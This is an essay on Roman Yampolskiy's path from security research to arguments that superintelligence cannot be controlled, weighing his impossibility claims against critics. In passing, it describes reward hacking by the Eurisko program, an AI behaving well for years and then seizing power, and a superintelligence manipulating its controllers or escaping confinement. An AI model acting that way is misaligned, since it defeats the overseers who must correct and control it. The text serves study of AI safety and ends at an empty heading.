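# Roman Yampolskiy's path from computer security to calls for a ban on superintelligence

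## From biometrics to AI safety engineering

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on computer security and AI safety. He joined the university in 2008, founded its Cybersecurity Lab, and began publishing on the dangers of machines smarter than people around 2011. He first proposed to address those dangers through engineering, by building systems that can prove they are safe. He later concluded that nobody can control such machines, and since 2024 he has been best known for putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 99.9 percent. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

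In 2012, Yampolskiy already expected a badly designed superintelligence to cause human extinction as a side effect of pursuing its goals. Over the following decade, his opinion of the remedy changed more than his view of the danger.

Narrow AI does one task or a few, such as predicting how proteins fold. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any task a human can do, though some people use the term more loosely. A superintelligence is better than all humans in all domains. In his early papers, Yampolskiy expected AGI to turn into superintelligence quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version does so again. The control problem, in his wording, is how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. Value alignment means making an AI's goals match what people want or value.

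### Poker bots and AI-complete problems

Yampolskiy earned his doctorate at the University at Buffalo in 2008 with a dissertation on intrusion detection, the automatic detection of unauthorised people or programs in a computer system. His test case was online poker. He told the podcast host Lucas Perry in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety, Possible Minds, and Simulated Worlds* (2018) that the poker rooms of the time were full of bots and that he ran a few himself. The dissertation applied behavioural biometrics, which recognises users by how they act rather than by physical traits such as a fingerprint or an iris. His system used a player's strategy as the signature and looked for play that did not match it. The system performed much better once he added information about the circumstances in which a player had acted.

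A player's style can help check whether the person at the table owns the account, which is most of what a poker room needs, though it can't single out one person among thousands. Yampolskiy's *Human computer interaction based intrusion detection* surveyed methods that similarly rely on a user's abilities, preferences or knowledge. Parts of his dissertation anticipated his later work on AI safety. He studied artificial profiles that an impostor might use to fool the detector, and he extended the method from people to programs, with a new CAPTCHA (a test that people pass and software fails) to keep bots out of the game. By his own account, he next asked whether such defences could keep up as the programs grew more capable.

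A CAPTCHA works only while machines can't solve its puzzle, so its designer has reason to ask which puzzles are fundamentally hard. Since the 1980s, researchers had loosely called a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would require general human-level intelligence. In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy tried to define the term precisely. He modeled his definition on NP-completeness. NP-complete problems are so closely related that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all. He imagined a "human oracle", a function that takes a string of text and returns whatever answer the combined minds of humanity could give. He defined an AI problem as any problem the oracle can solve. Such a problem is AI-complete if a program can convert every other AI problem into it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's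 length.

His first example was the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. The oracle can pass it by definition, since it consists of human minds. Any other problem the oracle can solve is a string of text, and so is its solution, so the judge can pose the problem as a question and expect the solution as the reply. This converts the problem into one item in a Turing test with almost no work. A machine that could pass every such test could therefore solve every AI problem. Chess does not qualify, because a position on a chessboard holds too little information to encode an arbitrary question.

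The argument requires a judge who may ask anything and expects the best answer any human could give, whereas a machine in an ordinary Turing test only has to pass for an average person, ignorance included. Yampolskiy told Perry that such a machine has to match human stupidity as well as human intelligence. He also defined a second oracle that returns the average human answer. With that oracle, the proof gives a weaker result, that a machine which passes an unrestricted test can do whatever an average person can do by text. Even this result supports his conclusion that some single skills bring general ability with them.

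### Habits from security

Perry asked how much of the security research carried over to superintelligence. Yampolskiy answered that pretty much all of it did, and added that many people come to AI safety from philosophy, economics or political science without the tools to see it as a computer science problem.

Yampolskiy brought from computer security the habit of assuming an adversary. In his view, a proof of safety has to hold even against people who deliberately alter the system, because flipping a few bits in a friendly machine may make it the exact opposite of friendly. He also distrusted combinations, since joining two safe programs often creates a back door that neither had alone, and a patch can introduce new holes. He therefore gave little weight to engineers' ability to control narrow systems such as chess programs, because systems shown to be safe on their own may not remain safe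 when someone builds them into a general one.

Yampolskiy thought AI was worse than anything in his old field in one respect, because a failure of superintelligence might allow no second attempt, whereas a person whose credit card number is stolen can get a new card. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) argues that cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to keep that number at zero, which is impossible. (The co-author is his spell-checking software, which he credited as a joke, as he explained in Daily Philosophy's *Roman Yampolskiy on the dangers of AI*.) Anyone who accepts both claims about AI safety has accepted most of the case for his later pessimism. Ordinary security experience shows that no defence is perfect, but experience with hacked networks cannot settle whether the first serious failure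 of a very capable AI would be beyond repair.

He applied the same thinking to a machine's goals. Many AI systems are guided by a reward or utility function, an internal score of how well things are going. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* treats that score as something to protect against wireheading, in which a system raises its score directly instead of doing the work. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, had already done this. One of its rules searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them, so that it seemed partly responsible for every success. Lenat responded by putting the scoring code where Eurisko could not change it. Yampolskiy expected this kind of protection to work for early systems but to backfire with a superintelligence, which could bypass it or manipulate the people who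 controlled access. He judged the problem unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain capacity.

### Safety engineering in place of machine ethics

Yampolskiy set out his programme in *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach*, a 2011 conference paper that appeared in print in 2013. He described the growing literature on how to let machines make ethical decisions and whether to give them rights as misguided. He proposed instead AI safety engineering, a science of building AI systems that their makers can show to be safe. He also challenged researchers to develop systems "capable of proving that they are in fact safe" even under recursive self-improvement.

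Yampolskiy told Perry that philosophers have argued about ethics for millennia without agreement, and that moving the argument into a machine does not make it easier. He added that every ethical theory backfires in some cases. A machine that decides for itself how to prevent human suffering might conclude that the best way is to have no humans, and one could defend that reasoning philosophically. Perry replied that such a machine would have the wrong values, and that someone has to face the ethics eventually, since even a perfectly obedient AI carries out the morality of whoever gives it orders. Yampolskiy conceded that he had no solution. His objection is a good argument against letting a machine settle moral questions alone, but people still have to say what they want the machine to do.

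In 2012, Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), expanded the paper's argument in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. The 2011 challenge required a system to prove itself safe, which a machine might have done under strong enough confinement. The 2012 version required the system to have human-friendly values and provably retain them, and Yampolskiy and Fox ruled out confinement as a solution.

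Yampolskiy and Fox argued that rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics cannot cover every situation, and that a machine smarter than its makers will find the gaps. Law works among people because they fear punishment and gain from trade. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that law-abiding robots would keep respecting human property long after they surpassed human skills. Yampolskiy and Fox replied that an AI far more powerful than the state could evade punishment and would need nothing that people had to sell. They also argued that a machine would not become kinder as it became more intelligent, because a system that pursues a goal has reason to protect that goal from change.

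They accepted sealed hardware as a stopgap. Yampolskiy had worked out a protocol for it, one version of which limits people to "safe questions". For example, a scientist might have two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop, and not know which to try first. The scientist is allowed to ask the AI to choose. Since a human devised both cures, neither can be a trick by the AI, and the answer is too short to hide much of a message. If the AI chooses badly, the cure comes three years late. The scheme is neat, but people can only use it to learn what they could have found out without a superintelligence.

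Yampolskiy and Fox called the remaining problem the grand challenge. A safety mechanism has to keep working after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human interference. Ideally, each generation produces a proof, which outsiders can check, that it and its next upgrade are safe. They acknowledged that errors multiply as a design grows more complex, and that a single bug would void the guarantee. Another obstacle is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that approves a successor has to trust the successor's reasoning, and if both reason by the same rules, the theorem may stop the AI from proving that the trust is justified. They saw the AI itself as a powerful ally because it would work to preserve its own goals, though it would work just as hard if those goals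 were wrong.

They wanted to restrict research until someone could meet the challenge. Review boards like those for medical experiments would allow narrow AI research, while work that might lead to AGI would face anything from supervision to a complete ban. Yampolskiy's present call for prohibition comes partly from this proposal, though in 2012 the restrictions were meant to allow time to find the proof.

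Yampolskiy and Fox announced "AI Safety Engineering" as a new name, but in the same passage they described "AI safety research" as a field that already had common themes. Biographical accounts often credit Yampolskiy with coining the term "AI safety" in 2011, but the papers show only that he and Fox named an engineering discipline within an existing field. They said that some work had begun, citing Diana Gordon's papers from 1998 onwards on assuring the behaviour of software agents. They also cited Eric Drexler's 1986 suggestion that people confine superhuman machines and study their output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, too, had been writing about "Friendly AI" for years.

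### An inventory of solutions

Alongside his own work, Yampolskiy (2012) reviewed and graded dozens of other people's AI safety proposals in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* The title refers to the fear that a superintelligent machine might lack common sense and, when told to make everyone happy, surgically fix permanent smiles on human faces. He wrote that a ban on AI research "will not work" because no global government exists to pass or enforce it and some rogue scientist would break it anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the review boards he and Fox were proposing at about the same time, unless one reads the boards as a way to slow research down.

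He viewed confinement more favorably. Most experts thought it hopeless in the long run, but he argued that nobody had proved this and that prisons are useful even though some prisoners escape. He thought a machine with the goal of staying friendly through every round of self-improvement was very likely to work, but nobody knew how to build one. He also thought people might keep up by merging with machines, at the risk of losing their humanity. In 2012, the chance that the problem had no solution was one of many possibilities he listed.

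Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, replaced the list with a simpler scheme that sorts proposals by where the safety is supposed to come from. Societal proposals act on the people who might build AGI, and range from ignoring the issue through regulation to a total ban. External constraints, such as confinement, restrict a machine from outside. Internal design is meant to make the machine safe because of how it works. The scheme makes it easier to see what each kind of proposal depends on. A ban fails if one government defects, confinement fails if one guard is fooled, and a good design is no use until somebody knows how to write it. Overall, they found that many proposals had serious problems or would have little effect, but that others held enough promise to pursue. These findings are a reason to keep working and do not imply that the work must fail.

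Yampolskiy's book *Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach* (2015), from the same period, covers the singularity paradox at length and restates the case for safety engineering. Drozdek (2017), in *Ethics and intelligent systems*, refers readers to its sixth chapter for a summary of the solutions proposed up to then. Yampolskiy still approaches the problem as an engineer, arguing that philosophers have talked enough about ethics for machines and that scientists should work on making the machines safe.

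*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018) is a volume of about 500 pages that Yampolskiy edited, with chapters by many researchers. The collection reaches no single conclusion, but Yampolskiy was close to one himself. A month before publication, he told Perry that nobody had even a prototype of a safety mechanism that could control intelligent behaviour and scale to higher intelligence. His biggest open question was whether the control problem has a solution.

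The question came from his training in the theory of computation. No program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running. This is an impossibility result, a proof that no method can achieve a stated goal under stated assumptions, and a supervisor who knows it would not assign the problem to a student. Yampolskiy wanted safety researchers to find out whether their own problem was also unsolvable, and said he was working on a paper about it. In a later interview with Daily Philosophy, he called the control problem "unlikely to be solvable".

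### One universe per person

Before he reached that conclusion, Yampolskiy made one more constructive proposal. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) divided value alignment into three tasks: learning what each person values, combining those values in a way that everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He thought the second task was the hardest and probably impossible. Moral philosophers have not managed it in hundreds of years, and the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting also suggests that it can't be done, since no rule for merging people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

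Yampolskiy proposed that a superintelligent AI give each person a separate simulated universe, so that it would not have to satisfy billions of people in one world. Their wishes would not conflict because they would no longer share a world. Each universe would be so detailed that its owner could not tell it from the real one, and the AI would keep adjusting it to what that person wants. Someone who likes danger could live with it, and someone who wants to be a king could have a kingdom, with subjects who need not have any inner experience. People might enter as digital copies or stay in their bodies while robots look after them. Two people who agree on enough could share a universe, with the option of a "divorce".

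But many people want things outside their own experience. A doctor who wants to cure a disease, for example, wants actual patients to get well. Yampolskiy suggested that technology might make users "forget" they are in a simulation, but this would spare the doctor distress without curing anybody. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this difficulty in the 1970s with his "experience machine", and Yampolskiy had cited him in the paper on utility functions. That paper also describes an AI that receives a task, creates a virtual world in which the task is complete, and places itself inside. Yampolskiy counted this as a malfunction in the AI, but with the personal universe he proposed much the same arrangement as a benefit for people.

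The proposal also assumes that someone has already learned to read a person's values accurately and encode them in a computer. Even with one user per universe, the AI would need a measure of how well it was doing, and Yampolskiy admitted that such measures are notoriously hard to design and easy to abuse.

Every simulated universe runs on hardware in the real one, and some superintelligence has to manage that hardware and stop users with extreme wishes from sabotaging their neighbours. Yampolskiy counted it as an advantage that if the AI in charge of one universe fails, the damage stays inside that universe. But if the system that runs all the universes fails, everyone in them is affected. That system would also have to divide energy and computing power among people who may each want more, which brings back on a smaller scale the conflict of preferences that the scheme was meant to avoid.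 Yampolskiy listed the security of base reality among his concerns and left the safety of the underlying infrastructure for future work. But people would have to solve the control problem before the first universe could open, because they would need a superintelligence they could trust with all of them.

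## The theoretical argument that superintelligence cannot be controlled

In September 2026, Yampolskiy told Nate Hagens, host of The Great Simplification podcast, that it "surprisingly took me almost a decade" to see that he would never control a superintelligence. He now thinks it should have been obvious. A decade after his 2011 challenge to build machines that prove their own safety would be about 2020, which fits his writings. In 2016 he held that nobody can verify an AI with complete certainty. In the volume he edited in 2018, he called every step towards friendly AI impossible, although he told Perry that year that he did not know whether the control problem had a solution. In 2019 he still recommended working towards safer AI. In 2020 he argued that no design for a controllable superintelligence exists. So he seems to have held the belief for about two years before he published the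 full argument.

Yampolskiy told Hagens that he reached the conclusion by going through the tools that control would require and showing that each was impossible. The main tools are verification, prediction and explanation.

### Verification, prediction and explanation

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) defines a verifier as anything that checks a proof step by step, such as a mathematician, a whole profession or a program. Verifiers make mistakes, so each one needs another to check it, without end. In practice, the chain usually stops at a human, whose brain nobody knows how to verify. More checking raises the probability that a proof or a program is free of errors, but never to 100 percent. The same limit applies to AI, because AI is software.

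This argument depends on "verified" meaning "certain". By that standard, nobody has ever verified a theorem or a pocket calculator, so the argument cannot be used to distinguish dangerous machines from safe ones. Yampolskiy accepted this. He joked that his own argument was unverifiable but probably right, and wrote that probabilistic methods could give people as much assurance as they were willing to spend resources on.

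Yampolskiy also proposed in the paper that an intelligent system's capability and our control over it are a "conjugate pair", meaning that we can have more of one only by accepting less of the other. He offered this by analogy with position and momentum in quantum mechanics, without a derivation like the one Heisenberg made from the physics.

Prediction matters because testers usually work from a list of things that could go wrong. Yampolskiy told Hagens that testers of a flight-booking program can check that the plane does not leave after the traveller needs to arrive. Nobody can write such a list for a machine that does new physics. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he tried to prove that nobody can predict exactly and consistently what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its goals. He argued that if a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, that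 person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can predict all its decisions.

The proof assumes that anyone who can predict a decision could have made it unaided. But a clerk with a printout of a chess program and unlimited time could work out its next move by hand without knowing how to play well. Nobody could do this in practice for a superintelligence, because the program would be too large and the work would take too long, but that limit does not follow from the definition of "smarter".

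A bigger problem is that safety rarely depends on predicting every action. The developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its moves, but they could predict that it would try to win and that its moves would be legal. Yampolskiy acknowledges that his result leaves room for statistical prediction, and that people can often predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. People most want to know whether a superintelligence will stay within certain limits, and the proof does not show that this is impossible to predict.

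*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that for some decisions no explanation is both fully accurate and understandable. Its example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. An accurate explanation would list all hundred with the network's weights, which would be useless to the applicant. Giving only the top two would be readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted and the decision might have been different without them.

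In his general argument, Yampolskiy treats an explanation as lossless compression. A useful explanation must be shorter than the model and data behind the decision, yet keep everything relevant. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If every possible decision corresponds to a string, some decisions have no shorter explanation.

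The counting is correct, but the strings that cannot be compressed are the ones without a pattern, and a network that has learned to judge loans has learned patterns. The argument also requires an explanation to preserve everything, but a regulator who wants to know whether the network used applicants' race needs an accurate answer to only that question. Yampolskiy considers an AI that restricts itself to decisions it can explain, but advises against it because it would not always make the best decision. That drawback does not make explainability impossible, and people who fear extinction might well accept some worse decisions.

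The paper's second claim is that some accurate explanations will be too complex for any human to understand. In principle, one can convert a neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements. A person could read any line of it and still not understand the whole tree.

Yampolskiy's 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, brings this work together, with chapters on the separate limits followed by one on control. He argues that people cannot control a machine if they cannot foresee what it will do, understand its reasons or check its design. But each result rules out only perfect prediction, explanation or verification, and people control dogs, companies and aircraft with imperfect versions of all three. His conclusion follows only if he also shows, in the argument about control itself, that imperfect versions are not enough.

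### Four ways to control a car

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that superintelligence cannot be controlled. He presented parts of the argument at two meetings in 2021 and published the journal version as *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He limits the argument to what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and agrees that a simple program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable.

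He distinguishes four types of control with the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop.
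- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order. It drives to the gym because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

He then argues that no type gives people both safety and control.

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false". Someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order said. Either way, he says, the AI is not under control.

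The paradox shows that no system can obey every possible order. The same is true of a soldier or a dog, and this puts nobody in danger. An AI could reply that the order contradicts itself and do nothing. The car on the highway is a much better objection to explicit control, because the machine obeys perfectly and may kill the passenger. Yampolskiy says that a machine that follows orders to the letter is undesirable, so the paradox refutes a kind of control he had already rejected for better reasons.

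In discussing delegated control, Yampolskiy criticizes Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition. A superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up together for longer, and then act on that. Yampolskiy calls present-day humanity H0 and represents the extrapolated version by an H with a very large number. The AI would serve the extrapolated humanity. If H0 found that humanity's wishes unacceptable, the AI would have to override the people now alive or change them until they agreed. The extrapolated humanity might also decide that it is wrong to bring new people into existence, and let the species die out.

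Yampolskiy generalises this to any AI that acts as an ideal adviser. If its values were the same as ours, he says, it would be of little use, and if they differ, we are neither in control nor safe. This confuses values with knowledge. A good doctor shares the patient's wish to get well, and is useful because she knows which drug will work. The argument works better against Yudkowsky's proposal, which lets the machine revise people's wishes.

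The argument shows more about control than about safety. Yampolskiy compares people under a benevolent superintelligence to babies, who are far better off with parents than without them but are not in charge. He says that losing control to an AI does not necessarily mean an existential risk. Because his control problem requires both safety and control, a future in which machines are in charge and look after people well counts as a failure. Many people would dislike that future, but it is very different from extinction.

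This leaves implicit and aligned control, which are what most engineers would want. Yampolskiy gives them much less space, describing them as intermediate points that trade safety against control and guarantee neither. His car example does not fit this description well. A car that pulls onto the shoulder is much safer than one that stops in a traffic lane, and the passenger still gets the stop he asked for. The car that drives to the gym takes away the passenger's control without making him any safer. Safety and control may conflict in a superintelligence, but the example doesn't show that they always do.

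von Wendt and Ellen summarised the paper on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, and one commenter attacked this step. The commenter agreed that controlling superintelligence is a severe problem, but complained that Yampolskiy had treated two extreme cases, poorly, and waved away everything in between. Nothing in the summary supported the claim that no intermediate design could work. The full paper has little more to offer on the point. Yampolskiy even writes there that people might find an equilibrium, giving up some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with only a limited degree of risk.

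### A theorem about regulators

Yampolskiy also draws on impossibility results from other fields, including control theory, economics and voting theory. If controlling an AI requires solving a problem that mathematicians have proved unsolvable, nobody can control the AI. His example from control theory is a theorem about regulators, devices that keep a system in a desired state despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with a room. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and so cannot regulate one.

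The theorem is about the best possible regulator, but a regulator can be far from the best and still be useful. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Ashby that makes this clear. Ashby shows that regulators that work by correcting errors can never be 100 percent efficient, because a regulator that removed every error would have no information left to act on. An ordinary thermostat is a regulator of this kind, and it keeps a room comfortable without any model of draughts or sunlight.

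Yampolskiy could answer that a superintelligence, unlike a room with a thermostat, might search for gaps in its controller's model. I think this is the real worry, and a serious one, but it comes from the security researcher's habit of assuming an adversary, which is not an assumption of Conant and Ashby's theorem.

The other borrowed results need the same scrutiny, because each one supports the argument only if control depends on what it rules out. In the post by von Wendt and Ellen, Yampolskiy asks researchers to work out how dozens of such theorems apply to AI, since he did not have time to do most of them himself. The theorems are proved, but for many of them researchers still have to show the connection to AI control. Linda Linsefors, who gave feedback on the summary, nevertheless considered this survey one of the most important parts of the paper and thought the summary had undersold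 it.

### Programs built to be checked

Of the results the argument borrows, Rice's theorem, from computer science, is the closest to AI. A property of a program's behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property. Safety is such a property, so nobody can build a universal safety test.

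Engineers, however, need only a way to check the program they have written, not a test that works for every program, and they can write their program to make checking easier. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, says that people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine that arrived from outer space, but that fortunately this is not the task. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has similarly argued against predictions of doom, saying that AI is not a natural phenomenon because people design and build it.

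Yampolskiy agrees that this is right in theory but says it will not help in practice. He says a leading machine learning conference draws more than 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there draws perhaps 100. That suggests about a 1 percent chance that safety-minded researchers will build the first AGI. If each of them is ten times as productive as other researchers, the chance rises to about 9 percent. He concludes that in the remaining 91 percent of cases, people will face what is effectively an arbitrary AI.

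This reply is no longer an argument for impossibility. If the odds depend on workshop attendance, more hiring or a change in the law could improve them. A carelessly designed AI is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem does not imply that any particular program is impossible to check. Yampolskiy may be right that companies will build something nobody can verify, but that would be a result of the companies' choices rather than a mathematical limit.

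Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, turn the design objection into a technical proposal. They agree that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but point out that developers can build AIs from a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned. They also want a constraint that forces the AI to halt after a finite number of steps. The architecture would then guarantee alignment, and nobody would have to test for it afterwards.

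Halting alone does not make a machine safe, since a program can do something terrible and then stop. Melo and colleagues also need a function that captures human values and preferences to judge the AI against, and nobody has one. Still, their proposal shows that a property can be undecidable for programs in general and yet provable for some of them.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers them and sides with Yampolskiy. He credits Yampolskiy with introducing "unverifiability" as an informal term for a limit on advanced AI, and defines it precisely. He accepts that a fixed, finite system can in principle be verified at a single moment, but the check may take far too long. A memory of only 300 bits has 2^300 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and in the worst case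 no known shortcut avoids a search of that kind. If the guarantee has to cover every possible finite system, the problem becomes undecidable again.

Gumbau Mezquita's main addition concerns machines that rewrite themselves. He proves that even if such a machine has been certified as safe, no algorithm can determine in general whether it will still be safe after its next modification. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of staying safe. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing in the relevant sense, and he classes these as narrow AI.

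This argument is more rigorous than Yampolskiy's, and it bears directly on the 2012 hope that each generation of a self-improving machine would prove the next one safe. But it holds only "in general", so developers could still build a system that accepts only those modifications it can prove harmless. Gumbau Mezquita recognises such methods but regards them as sacrifices, because they limit what the system can become. Melo and colleagues would presumably accept the sacrifice. They disagree about how much generality a system has to give up before its makers can verify it, which neither paper measures, and about whether the result would still deserve the name AGI.

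Some of Yampolskiy's colleagues propose using AI to help with the checking. In his 2020 paper, he answers that a controller must be at least as smart as the machine it controls, so people would need a controlled superintelligence before they could build one. Gumbau Mezquita similarly argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI is itself a general AI and needs a supervisor too.

Yet checking a solution is sometimes much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. Yampolskiy's own 2016 paper describes verifiers that can quickly confirm solutions to problems that may be very hard to solve. A weaker agent can therefore supervise a stronger one when the work comes with evidence that is easy to check. Nobody knows how to produce such evidence that a plan will not harm people, so the supervisors' problem is unsolved, but the argument from intelligence alone does not show that it is unsolvable.

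### What "impossible" means

Yudkowsky said that "impossible" can mean either that someone has a mathematical proof, given certain axioms, or "I can't see any way to do that." He had always used the word in the second sense, he said. Yampolskiy quotes this and says that he is aiming for a proof.

Much of Yampolskiy's case rests on the lack of a known solution. He repeats that nobody has even a prototype of a control mechanism, and he puts the burden of proof on those who think the problem is solvable. It is fair to ask people who want to build a dangerous machine to show that it is safe. But Yampolskiy claims that a controllable superintelligence *cannot exist*, and the lack of a known solution doesn't prove that. As Yudkowsky says in another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, such a claim covers every possible design for a mind, and a single counterexample would refute it.

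Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, draws the opposite lesson from the lack of progress. In his experience, people usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible, and early failures are little evidence of which it will be. He adds that a proof of impossibility would help everyone agree not to build the machine. Yampolskiy includes Christiano among researchers who think control is possible, and replies to them all that they offer opinions while he has impossibility results. His results concern perfect prediction, universal tests and optimal regulators, and Christiano's optimism does not depend on any of those.

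In 2026, Hagens asked Yampolskiy how other experts had received his work. Yampolskiy said that some call it obviously true, since everyone knows that no software is completely safe, and that nobody has really produced a counterargument. But people who agree that no software is completely safe can still expect a particular system to work well for as long as it is needed. The impossibility papers support the claim that nobody can guarantee a system's safety, which is different from the claim that the system will probably fail.

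Yampolskiy answers that the difference disappears when a single failure could be final. In the 2020 paper he writes that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety." He told Hagens that developers are trying to build a "perpetual safety machine", which must never make a serious mistake, however intelligent it becomes and whoever attacks it. He compared this to perpetual motion. The comparison makes his argument look stronger than it is, because perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy and he has no comparable law for AI. But if the first serious failure would be final, the safety requirement is as strict as he says.

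Yampolskiy is not consistent about partial safety, though. He ends the same paper by calling for more safety research, because people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts and this is much better than doing nothing. He also suggests replacing a single all-powerful system with a collection of narrow ones, which would be easier to control. In 2026 he still said that confinement gains time. If such measures reduce the danger, partial safety is worth having, and the size of the remaining danger depends on how well they work, which none of his proofs can establish.

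## What past AI failures show

Past AI failures might give a better idea of how likely a disaster is. In the mid-2010s Yampolskiy sorted the ways an AI might become dangerous, and then collected examples of actual failures.

### Eight pathways to a dangerous machine

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Yampolskiy sorted the ways an AI can become dangerous by timing and cause, which gives eight categories. He thought the film plot in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels was probably the least likely pathway. The examples below are his.

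| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On purpose | An insider sabotages the code | A hacker reverses the goal of a system that was curing cancer |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system mishears a spoken command |
| Environment | People run a program they received from extraterrestrials | A cosmic ray changes one bit of memory |
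| The system itself | A self-improving AI develops goals of its own | An AI behaves well for years, then seizes power |

A cosmic ray could make a safe AI unfriendly if the AI stored its friendliness as a single binary digit, 1 for friendly and 0 for unfriendly, and the ray turned the 1 into a 0. This case belongs under environment, after deployment, because the system was already in use, nobody meant any harm, and the change came from outside. If a hacker changed the same digit, the machine would behave in exactly the same way, but the case would move to the top row. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Error-correcting memory protects against stray particles but not against a hacker who has the password. However, an engineer could fairly call it a design mistake to store anything so important in one digit, and Yampolskiy accepts that most problems fit more than one cell.

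*Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out that the scheme is meant to cover every path, regardless of how likely it is or how much damage it would do. The table therefore gives a program from extraterrestrials the same standing as a badly chosen goal. That is reasonable for a checklist, but the table doesn't show how probable each path is.

Yampolskiy called deliberate malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety, because someone who wants a harmful machine can also build in every other kind of fault. This also gave him an answer to critics who say the dangers are side effects that may never appear, since a machine built to do harm would be dangerous without them. But a weapon that does what its maker wants is under its maker's control, so his worst case in 2015 was largely about what people would choose to do with AI. His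 later worry is that nobody will be able to control it.

In 2016, he and Federico Pistono followed this with a paper on malevolent AI. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker wrote that researchers had published hundreds of papers on making a safe machine but none on how someone might make a malevolent one. Pistono and Yampolskiy compared their work to that of doctors, who study how diseases spread in order to fight them, and to computer security, where researchers publish attacks as well as defences. They warned that a safety mechanism that cannot resist malicious people does not count as a working one.

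### A timeline of failures

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also listed 16 AI failures from 1959 to 2016. Yampolskiy admitted only failures of the intelligence that a system was supposed to have, left out hacking and other deliberate causes, and counted only the first occurrence of each kind. He thanked his Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples. The entries include these:

- 1959: The General Problem Solver, an early AI program, failed to solve real-world problems.
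- 1983: A nuclear early-warning system reported an attack that was not happening.
- 2010: Stock-trading software caused a trillion-dollar "flash crash".
- 2011: A digital assistant, told to "call me an ambulance", began to address its user as Ambulance.
- 2015: A robot that handled car parts grabbed and killed a man.
- 2016: A self-driving car had a fatal accident.

Yampolskiy drew a general rule from the list: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." He admitted that the rule might seem trivial, but he used it to predict that joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny, that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways a human doctor would not, and that a robot on Mars will misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater. Since an AGI could do everything narrow systems do, he expected it to fail in all the same ways and in new ones, possibly including one that threatens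 humanity. He predicted that failures would become more frequent and more severe in proportion to AI's capabilities.

Yampolskiy published the argument in a journal in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018), where he called the collection a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures. A popular version, *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (Mind Matters, 2020), lists 20 cases, none from after 2016. In 2024, he told Lex Fridman that he had stopped collecting them because there were too many (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Lex Fridman Podcast).

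People who work in computer security live with failures like these. According to Yampolskiy's "Fundamental Theorem of Security", every security system eventually fails. Breaches are usually partial, and a thief may get only some of the data. But Yampolskiy thinks AGI safety either holds completely or fails completely, with no second attempt.

### What the list leaves out

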